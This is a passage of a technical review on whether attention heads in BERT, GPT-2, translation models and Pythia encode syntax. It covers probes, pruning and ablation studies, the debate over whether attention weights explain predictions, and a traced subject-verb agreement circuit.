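The value matrices can do so well, even though attention weights depend only on queries and keys, because a layer's values change what it writes to the residual stream, and later layers compute their queries and keys from that stream. New values in layer 6 can therefore redirect attention in layer 12, even if every query and key matrix stays frozen. Changes to the feed-forward layers can have the same effect. A grammatical attention pattern depends on both the attention head and everything below it, so it's hard to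 credit the grammar to that head alone.

Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that the value matrices align best with syntax. For the best attention head, the values beat the queries by only about one point, so the conclusion depends mostly on the average over all heads. Training the values improved many heads, while training the queries and keys improved only a few.

The parser attached words about equally well whichever part was trained, so it evidently didn't need attention weights that look like a tree. For labelling the links, though, the dense matrices mattered more than the queries, keys and values, and training only the dense matrices was on average slightly better than training everything.

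### Many attention heads per relation, and many relations per attention head

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in their survey of the early work, *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, report that the information about one relation is often spread over several attention heads, and that one head can serve several relations.

In the English experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, trees scored 52.0% when the method used up to four attention heads per relation and direction, but 37.4% when it used only one. The best attention head for a relation therefore evidently misses a good part of it. Four heads for each of 12 relations in two directions would make 96, but the method used only half that many because many heads served more than one relation.

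A simpler version of the method ignored the relations and used the same eight attention heads for every word, four in each direction. It still attached 51.2% of words correctly. Using different heads for different relations therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, although it also makes it possible to label the links.

In multilingual BERT, similar attention heads tend to capture subjects in different languages, except in Japanese. For adjectives, French and German share two heads, even though most French adjectives follow their noun and German ones precede it. A head that always attended to the next word couldn't link adjectives to nouns in both orders, though Limisiewicz and colleagues note that a few very common French adjectives, such as "petit", come before the noun.

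It is hard to say how many attention heads are syntactic because the studies that counted them used different models and criteria. Limisiewicz and Mareček list estimates from 0% to 46%. Few heads produce a better tree than a chain baseline, so a study with that criterion will count far fewer syntactic heads than one that only requires a head to capture a single relation.

### Models that read from left to right

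GPT-2's mask blocks attention to later tokens, so a head can link two words only by attending from the later one to the earlier one. In "She cooked the fresh fish", it can attend from the verb "cooked" to its subject "She" and from the object "fish" to "cooked", but not in the other direction. A test that measures only attention from dependents to governors would therefore miss every English subject that comes before its verb.

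Aoyama and Wilcox and *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* get around this by taking, for each word, the other word with the strongest attention link to *or* from it. This is reasonable, but it slightly favors links from early words, because the second token of a text divides its attention between two tokens and the twentieth between twenty.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used a different measure on the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They ran it on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and calculated what share of the attention weight connects grammatical partners:

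$$\mathrm{DepAl} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the sentences, and $\mathrm{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if an automatic parser finds a dependency relation between tokens $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence. That token receives 57% of all attention on average, apparently because attention goes there by default when nothing else in the sentence is relevant.

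The share was highest in the third to fifth of the 12 layers, which Vig and Belinkov call the middle layers. It was about 22% in the best layer, according to Limisiewicz and Mareček. But unlike the tests on BERT, this measure includes no positional baseline. The attention head with the highest share, 42%, attends to the previous token whatever the sentence, and neighbouring tokens are grammatical partners 42% of the time. The figure falls to 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. Attention also spans the shortest distances in the third to fifth layers, so the peak is probably due in large part to short-range attention and is only weak evidence of syntax.

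In a sentence about "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", an attention head in GPT-2's last layer attends from "Germany" to "prospects". A dependency test would mark this as wrong because the two words have no direct grammatical relation. But the next word is likely to be a verb with "prospects" as its subject, so attending to "prospects" is useful for predicting it. Because GPT-2 predicts the next token, grammatical information about a word often has to be available one position before that word. Scores based on dependency relations may therefore understate how much grammatical information a left-to-right model's attention carries.

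The degree of specialization seems to vary among more recent models. In the patching experiments of *Separating Syntax from Language*, the strongest attention heads in Llama 3 and the multilingual model Aya-Expanse had roughly three to five times the average effect in their layer. In mGPT, another multilingual model, the strongest had less than twice the average. Causal studies of subject-verb agreement, such as *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), also compare attention heads across languages.

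### Translation models

The earliest of these tree experiments used translation models rather than BERT or GPT. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained models to translate from English into seven languages and extracted a tree from each attention head in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence. Their best tree, from the English-Chinese model, attached 38.9% of words correctly, compared with 35.1% for a chain linking each word to the next and 10.1% for random weights.

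Only 16 of the 336 attention heads in the seven encoders beat the chain baseline, mostly by less than a point, and the better trees largely consisted of links between neighbouring words. No head in the Turkish model matched the baseline, but that model was trained on only about 200,000 sentence pairs, compared with 51 million for the Czech one. As with BERT, extracting whole trees from single attention heads is a poor way to find syntax, and for translation models the result is close to negative.

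### How representative is the evidence?

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers published up to July 2025 on syntax in Transformer language models. Of these papers, 69% study only English and 91% include it. Of the more than 3,000 results, 30% come from BERT and 58% from BERT and its variants combined. Only 13% of the studies compare models that use context on both sides of a word with models that use only the context before it. The review excluded architectures with a separate encoder and decoder, so it does not cover translation models.

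Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, and among 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntax. These figures are based on each paper's own conclusions, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

Across 56 studies, researchers most often located syntax in the middle layers, though usually as the easiest place to recover it rather than the only place. The older survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček reports the same for BERT and GPT-2. They guess that the lowest layers handle simple links, such as those between neighbouring words, while the highest specialize in the training task.

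Graichen and colleagues conclude that researchers still know little about why syntactic representations emerge or how a model uses them. Only 19% of the studies intervene on the model, and the rest observe it. Graichen and colleagues tried to combine the findings on mechanisms, but once they sorted the studies by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too different to compare.

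They also noticed that probes succeed about equally often on all the phenomena, even though models handle some, such as agreement, much better than others, such as negation. This suggests that a probe's success doesn't show how well a model handles a phenomenon, since the two should otherwise vary together.

### Does readable syntax predict good grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) measured how well a probe can recover dependency trees from 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them left-to-right. They tested whether this predicts how well each model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

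Their probes work on the models' internal vectors, not on attention weights. The best-known type learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them in the tree. In "She cooked the fresh fish", "she" and "fish" are two links apart, because both attach to "cooked". A spanning tree over the estimated distances then gives the probe's version of the sentence structure.

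They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

The two measures were almost unrelated. With the probe above, a tree score 10 points higher went with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, a difference that could well be chance ($p = 0.12$). With a probe that predicts each word's governor, there was no relationship. Subject-verb agreement showed no link either, although it ought to depend on finding the subject.

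The one exception was agreement between a pronoun like "themselves" and its antecedent, where two of the three probes predicted performance. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax. It predicted performance on irregular word forms, so a single correlation among so many tests is weak evidence.

They also checked individual sentences from four difficult sets to see whether the probe found the link that matters, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model passed the test. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

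This is fairly strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by their grammar, but weaker evidence that the models don't use tree structure. With only 32 models, a modest relationship could go unnoticed. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also shows that the probes lose accuracy when related words are far apart or deep in the tree, so a limit of the probes may explain the missing relationship. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to BLiMP sentences with probes that detect grammaticality itself. The probabilities do better overall, but on some sets the probes do better in nearly every model.

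### The case for discrete grammatical units

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) thinks it is remarkable that language models often don't spread grammatical distinctions over thousands of units, as a neural network could. She calls a piece of grammar "near-discrete" if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling it and a person can interpret what that part does.

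Her clearest example comes from a translation model older than the Transformer. Changing one unit's activation at the word "supported" switched the French translation from the past tense, "a appuyé", to the present, "appuie". Among Transformers, she cites BERT's attention head for possessives, which links "its" to "plant" across five intervening tokens. She also cites an example of grammar outside attention, a unit in GPT-2's feed-forward layers that raises the probability of question words such as "which" and "where".

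Boleda doesn't claim that such units work alone. Networks are redundant, so other units can often take over when researchers remove one. Most units also have several functions. She cites an analysis of GPT-2 small that found that about 90% of its attention heads respond to more than one kind of pattern. She finds the remaining 10% notable because nothing in the architecture requires an attention head to have only one function.

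Her view is compatible with the results of Agarwal and colleagues, who compared whole trees across models. A model could have a sharply defined unit for tense or possessives without that affecting its tree score. Her own requirement of causal involvement is a bigger problem for her view. The tense unit meets this requirement, because the translation changed when researchers changed the unit. But for most of the syntactic attention heads she cites, the original studies only compared attention weights with treebanks.

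## Does the model need its syntactic heads?

Whether a model needs its syntactic heads can be divided into three questions. The first is whether a head's attention weights affect its output, since even a large weight may have little influence. The second is whether the trained model would do worse without the head, since a head can have influence and still be unnecessary. The third is whether the model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar, even if it doesn't rely on it afterwards. Researchers have tested each question separately, and the answers differ.

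### Attention that rests on a marker

BERT's input has a separator after each piece of text. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each with two paragraphs and up to 128 tokens, and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separators. Evenly spread attention would give the two separators in a segment about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues think attention heads attend to the separator when no word is relevant. The softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. In attention head 8-10, which connects objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the separator instead collected a summary of the text for other heads to read, its own attention should range widely over the segment, but more than 90% of it goes to the two separators.

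They also calculated the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which shows how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. For attention to the separator, the gradients become very small from layer 5 onwards, where this attention also becomes heavy, so slightly changing it hardly affects BERT's predictions. This supports the resting-place idea, although a gradient only describes small changes.

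### A large weight on a short vector

The output of an attention head depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token $j$ after the value and output matrices have transformed it. They measure each token's contribution by the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$.

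Suppose "fish" gives 0.80 of its attention to the separator and 0.15 to "cooked". If the separator's transformed vector has length 0.5 and the verb's has length 4, the separator contributes a vector of length 0.40 and the verb one of length 0.60, so the verb adds more to the output even though its attention weight is less than a fifth of the separator's.

In BERT-base, attention heads that put more weight on a separator tend to give it a shorter transformed vector (rank correlation −0.69), so the two effects tend to cancel out. Separators therefore contribute little when contribution is measured by vector length, which fits well with the idea that they are a resting place for attention.

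For ordinary words, the correlation is only −0.06. The treebank tests ignored the markers, so this kind of cancellation probably doesn't undermine their results much. But rarer words have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while attention weights barely correlate with frequency. A very common word like "the" therefore tends to contribute less than its weight suggests.

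Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-English translation model by using attention to match each English word with its German source. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with attention weights alone and 25.0% with the lengths included.

These results also change the reading of an earlier finding about BERT. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that some attention heads attended more to nouns and direct objects after fine-tuning on certain tasks, but that these weights were negligible compared with those on the markers. Because the marker vectors are short, an object with a small weight could still contribute a substantial part of the output.

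### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

A broader dispute about attention weights began with an older type of network, the BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs with a single attention layer on top. This layer mixes the word vectors the BiLSTM produces, and the model makes its prediction from the mixture. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diagnoses in hospital notes.

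Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They found a set of weights that highlighted quite different words, including "was", and the prediction barely changed. Over many texts, even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. The main exception was patients the model identified as diabetic, perhaps because those predictions depend on a few telling words.

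In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be good even if others exist.

The simplest test was to train models that always attend equally to every word. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. We learn little from shuffling attention weights on such tasks, because the model doesn't need attention for them. On a diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

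Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. This worked, although the weights couldn't differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter next gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter, even for a different model.

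Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can give a *plausible* explanation, one that makes sense to a person. It is much harder to show that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes how the model reached its prediction. Because alternative models exist, they advised caution about treating attention weights as the one faithful account.

Neither paper tested Transformers, but one of the problems seems to apply to them too. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were weak because each word's vector in a BiLSTM already contains information from other words. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. In BERT, words' vectors take in information from one another from the first layer on. When "fish" attends to "cooked" in layer 8, its vector may receive information that came from somewhere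 else in the sentence.

An attention head can match a treebank perfectly and still have no influence on the model's prediction. The finding that Transformer attention follows syntax is therefore compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding, although *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the two as contradictory.

### Pruning a translation model

Voita and colleagues tested whether a trained model depends on particular attention heads. They used models that translate English into Russian, German or French. Each model's encoder has six layers with eight heads per layer.

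They looked for attention heads that follow four grammatical relations, in either direction, and checked them against the output of an automatic parser. These are the best scores for English-Russian, with the positional baseline after the slash:

| Link | Trained on the WMT translation data (%) | Trained on film subtitles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
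| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The heads identify objects well and adverbs poorly, much as in BERT. They identify subjects far better in the subtitle model than in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because over half of the subjects in subtitles are in the first or second person ("I", "you"), compared with about 9% in the WMT data. The subtitle model would then need the subject more often to produce the right Russian verb form.

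They also identified two other roles for attention heads. Positional heads put their strongest weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and one head in the first layer points to the rarest words in the sentence.

To find out which attention heads the model could do without, they multiplied the output of each one by a gate $g_i$ and trained the model to close as many gates as possible. A plain count of open gates provides no gradient to train on. They therefore made each gate random, with some chance of being exactly 0 and some chance of being exactly 1, and let training adjust those chances:

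$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{48} P(g_i \neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. By the end of training, almost every gate was reliably open or closed, so the attention heads with closed gates could be deleted. Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and froze the decoder, the half that produces the translation, so that it couldn't take over the functions of the deleted heads.

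On the WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder attention heads lowered the model's BLEU score by only 0.15 points from about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The subtitle model stayed within 0.25 points of its original score with only four attention heads.

Pruning removed the attention heads with recognisable roles last. When 17 heads were left in the subtitle model, every role was still present, including the syntactic ones. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so a role could move from one head to another.

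This is good evidence that the encoder benefits from having *some* attention head that links verbs to their objects and subjects, but weaker evidence that it benefits from any particular one. Voita and colleagues also didn't deliberately delete the syntactic heads to see whether the translations became ungrammatical, and BLEU measures overall translation quality.

### Removing attention heads without retraining

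Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models by setting their output to zero, without retraining the models. Their English-French model has 96 encoder heads. When they removed these one at a time, only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations.

They then kept just one attention head in a layer and left the other layers intact. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this never made a significant difference. It was also harmless in most layers of the translation model. However, in the decoder's last layer, keeping only one of the attention heads that read from the encoder lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points.

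Removing attention heads across the whole model did more damage. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss was to each one and removed the least important first. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and removing more made it fall sharply.

Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the encoder's attention heads with almost no loss in translation quality, but their models could adapt through retraining. When Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's heads without retraining and left everything else intact, BLEU fell from about 36 to around 30. These results don't conflict, because Michel and colleagues tested how much a finished model relies on its existing heads, while Voita and colleagues tested how few heads a model could manage with after retraining.

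### How redundancy hides importance

When two attention heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both would hurt performance. This may partly explain why Michel and colleagues found so few heads that mattered when removed one at a time, but a steep drop in performance when they removed many.

The result of an ablation can depend on when in training researchers run it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two attention heads in the third layer of a very small model, Pythia-14M, during training. At step 2,000, removing both heads damaged the layer's ability to distinguish word senses much more than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing just one did nearly as much damage as removing both.

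Redundancy also makes it harder to compare attention with feed-forward layers. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed each component in turn while a model carried out grammatical transformations of sentences. Several attention heads contributed to each transformation, but the model didn't depend on any single one. Attention accounted for 35% of the total effect and feed-forward layers for 65%. If attention heads can compensate for one another's removal more easily than whole feed-forward layers can, adding up the effects of single removals will underestimate attention's share.

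Making an attention head stronger avoids some of this difficulty. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scaled up the outputs of three attention heads in Pythia 1B, a left-to-right model, and tested it on sentences like "I know what she cooked", where "what" belongs to the gap after the verb. The model then scored higher on BLiMP's sentence pairs of this kind, or equally well where its score was already nearly perfect. This is more direct evidence about grammar than a BLEU score. It shows that these heads can help, though the model might still process such sentences correctly without them.

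### Training BERT without syntactic attention

Pruning a finished model can't show whether it needed syntactic attention in order to learn. Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model to 5 attention heads in the encoder, 9 in the decoder and 12 between the two, and it scored 28.90 BLEU. A model trained from scratch with exactly the same attention heads scored 28.41. A few attention heads are nearly enough to translate with, but the difference suggests that having more helps during training.

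In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from scratch and tested it at many points during training. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP and syntactic attention with the score that Aoyama and Wilcox also use, which takes the best attention head for each relation.

The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this drop, the syntactic attention score rose sharply and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and shortly afterwards the BLiMP score began to climb quickly. These changes happened in the same order in all three training runs. The jumps also remained when Chen and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with smoother measures, such as the average attention weight on the correct word.

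The order suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability, but both could result from something else in training. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \Big(\max_h \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^h_{ji}\Big)$$

The sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser linked, and each maximum is over all 144 attention heads. Suppose the strongest weight from "fish" to "cooked" anywhere in the model is 0.8, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3. The pair then adds $1.1\lambda$ to the loss. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical partners, and a negative one rewards it. When researchers delete a single attention head, the link can move to another head. Moving the link doesn't avoid this penalty, because the penalty covers every head.

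The table shows the loss and BLiMP accuracy for each setting, averaged over three runs. Lower loss is better, and random guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps (%) | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
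| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in BLiMP scores appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The results support a somewhat weaker claim, because the penalised models still did better than guessing and so learned some of what BLiMP tests. The averages at 300,000 steps are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 5 points for both the normal and the penalised models.

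More syntactic attention wasn't better either. Rewarding it lowered the loss early in training but later made the model much worse at predicting words. At 100,000 steps, average performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 59% instead of 74%. BLiMP accuracy stayed about the same.

Penalising syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly better model at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the penalised models learned around 6,000 steps. These models seemed to rely more on distant context and less on nearby words.

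The results depended heavily on when the penalty was removed. Removing it during that change, at around 6,000 steps, produced the worst models. Models that kept the penalty for longer never showed the sharp rise in syntactic attention, yet Chen and colleagues describe the damage to model quality as limited. If so, a model can apparently make up for much of what it missed.

They also compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. Models with stronger syntactic attention had neither a lower loss nor better BLiMP scores. BERT could still need syntactic attention if a certain amount is enough and all 25 models have it. In the models rewarded for syntactic attention, BLiMP scores began to rise before that attention had levelled off, which also suggests a threshold. A threshold might help explain why RoBERTa outperforms BERT even though its attention matches treebanks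 less well.

### Does the penalty block syntax or just useful attention?

Grammatically linked words are often the most useful for predicting each other. If BERT has to fill in the missing word in "She cooked the fresh ___", the verb is a good clue. A penalty on attention between the verb and its object makes that clue harder to use, whether or not the model represents anything like a grammatical object. The lower BLiMP scores might therefore come from a general loss of useful context.

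The models with rewarded attention predicted words much worse than the penalised models, with a loss of 2.39 compared with 2.02 at 100,000 steps, yet their BLiMP accuracy was as good as normal. A model can evidently be poor overall and keep its grammar, so the penalty's effect on BLiMP is probably more than a side effect of a worse model.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could affect something besides syntactic attention. They point out that it targets grammatical links specifically, and that when they made syntactic attention rise earlier or later, BLiMP accuracy still rose after it. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't separate the effect of grammatical links from the effect of words being close together and informative about each other. A better control would penalise attention between words that are equally close and equally informative but have no direct grammatical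 link. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, the grammatical links wouldn't be the cause.

The penalty also applies to any head that connects two grammatically related words, even one that attends broadly and follows no particular relation. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that BERT learns grammar better when related words can attend strongly to each other, but it doesn't show that BERT needs separate heads for different relations, like the ones Clark and colleagues found for objects and determiners.

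## How does a language model make a verb agree with its subject?

Penalising attention between grammatical partners makes BERT worse at grammar, but that experiment can't show what any particular attention head contributes. Subject-verb agreement is a good way to study individual heads because the right answer is a single word. A left-to-right model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". The two texts are well suited to activation patching because they differ in only one word.

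The model predicts the verb at "cabinet", the last word so far, but the information it needs is at "key" or "keys". The nearer noun is a distractor, and a model that agreed with it would wrongly predict "are" instead of "is" after "The key to the cabinets". The 2019 studies of attention weights lacked this kind of test.

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and neurons that together account for a behaviour. A circuit for agreement has to mark the subject as singular or plural, carry that mark to the position where the model predicts the verb, and use it to raise the score of the right verb form. Only attention can carry the mark from one position to another. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed this process through training in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. They studied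 one run of Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8 attention heads, and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m with different random seeds.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Their measures start from how strongly the model prefers one verb to the other. Take "The key to the cabinet" as the base sentence $b$ and "The keys to the cabinet" as the source sentence $s$:

$$G^b = \log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid b)}{p(\text{are}\mid b)}, \qquad G^s = \log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid s)}{p(\text{are}\mid s)}$$

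Both are averages over many pairs, with a singular sentence as the base in some and a plural sentence in others. A model that handles agreement has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. For the fully trained Pythia-1b, they are +3.48 and −3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

For a component or a set of components $C$, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

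Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears when we replace $C$'s activations with their average over many sentences. Sufficiency measures how far patching $C$ from the source sentence moves the preference towards its value when the subject itself changes. Ablating Yao and colleagues' final circuit lowers the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary. Patching it moves the preference to −2.29, so it is 83% sufficient. At 50% sufficiency, the model would be roughly undecided between "is" and "are".

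"Sufficient" is slightly misleading here, because the rest of the model keeps running and may contribute. Yao and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving the circuit alone and replacing the activations of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with those from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap hardly changed (3.54 instead of 3.48).

### Agreement comes early, but the circuit keeps changing

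A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. At training step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because they all favored singular verbs whatever the subject was. By step 2,000 of 143,000, median accuracy across the ten runs of Pythia-410m was 96.9%, and Pythia-1b reached 99.0%. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable, ending at 91.7% and 94.8% respectively. Pythia-1b's remaining errors involve a distractor noun of the opposite number, so the finished model still occasionally makes the verb agree with the wrong noun.

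Yao and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons at the subject noun by multiplying each one's activation by a gradient. The product estimates how strongly the neuron supports the right verb. They then counted how many top-ranked neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also tested every attention head at the position where the model predicts the verb. The table gives the results for Pythia-1b. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, and 15-7 means head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

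| Training step | Subject neurons needed | 15-7 (%) | 15-2 (%) | 13-7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49 | 31 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51 | 24 | 12 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43 | 18 | 22 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9 | 14 | 55 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4 | 14 | 67 |

Early in training, two attention heads in the last layer carried most of the signal, but by the end a head two layers lower, 13-7, had taken over. Neurons that had sent their signal through head 15-7, in the last layer, came to send it through 13-7 instead, and 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were still in the final set. The model's accuracy did not show these changes. A map of the circuit made at step 5,000 would have been correct for that checkpoint but wrong for the finished model.

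The smaller models behaved similarly, with exceptions. In the eight runs that trained normally, the number of subject neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In the other two runs, the training loss jumped suddenly, and afterwards the neuron sets were almost entirely new. The leading attention head changed in six of the ten runs, so the route often changes, but not always. The shrinking also depends somewhat on the threshold. With 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia-1b rises again at the end, probably because the finished circuit relies more on neurons at the verb's position, which this count leaves out.

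A model that relies on particular attention heads for grammar may not keep relying on the same ones. Yao and colleagues don't know why the change happens, but they guess that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful, then serves as scaffolding for a more specialised one.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

For the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from ten neurons at the subject noun, attention head 13-7, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb.

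The ten subject neurons are in layers 1 to 12, and they detect plurals. One in layer 5, for example, has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on singular nouns, about the same as on words that aren't nouns. The circuit seems to mark "keys" as plural and leave "key" unmarked. This might be related to why the early models always chose a singular verb, though nobody has tested the connection.

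Attention head 13-7 then carries the mark to "cabinet", where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 turn it into a choice of verb. One is active after plural subjects and makes "are", "were" and "have" more likely, while another is active after singular subjects and does the same for "is", "was" and "has". Only three of the eight neurons strengthen the model's preference for the right verb. The other five in the circuit weaken it, and ablating all five makes the preference about 25% stronger.

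The circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The larger set it was drawn from, attention head 13-7 and *all* the feed-forward neurons in the same layers and positions, scores only slightly higher, at 83% and 88%, with about six thousand times as many neurons. Neither includes the first feed-forward layer. Ablating that layer at the subject noun damages the model's predictions so badly that the result reveals little about agreement, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the model first works out the noun's number there. So the circuit explains much more about how information about the noun's number travels than about where it comes from. Yao and colleagues also chose some of the neurons by hand and don't present the circuit as complete. Attention head 15-2 and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal too.

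### Does the circuit work on other sentences?

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject. They then tested it on other structures and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Words between subject and verb | Example | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
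| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| None | The guard | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73 | 82 |

Sufficiency also changed little with new nouns (82%) or new verbs (85%). This is good evidence that the circuit handles agreement in general, not just for a few specific words.

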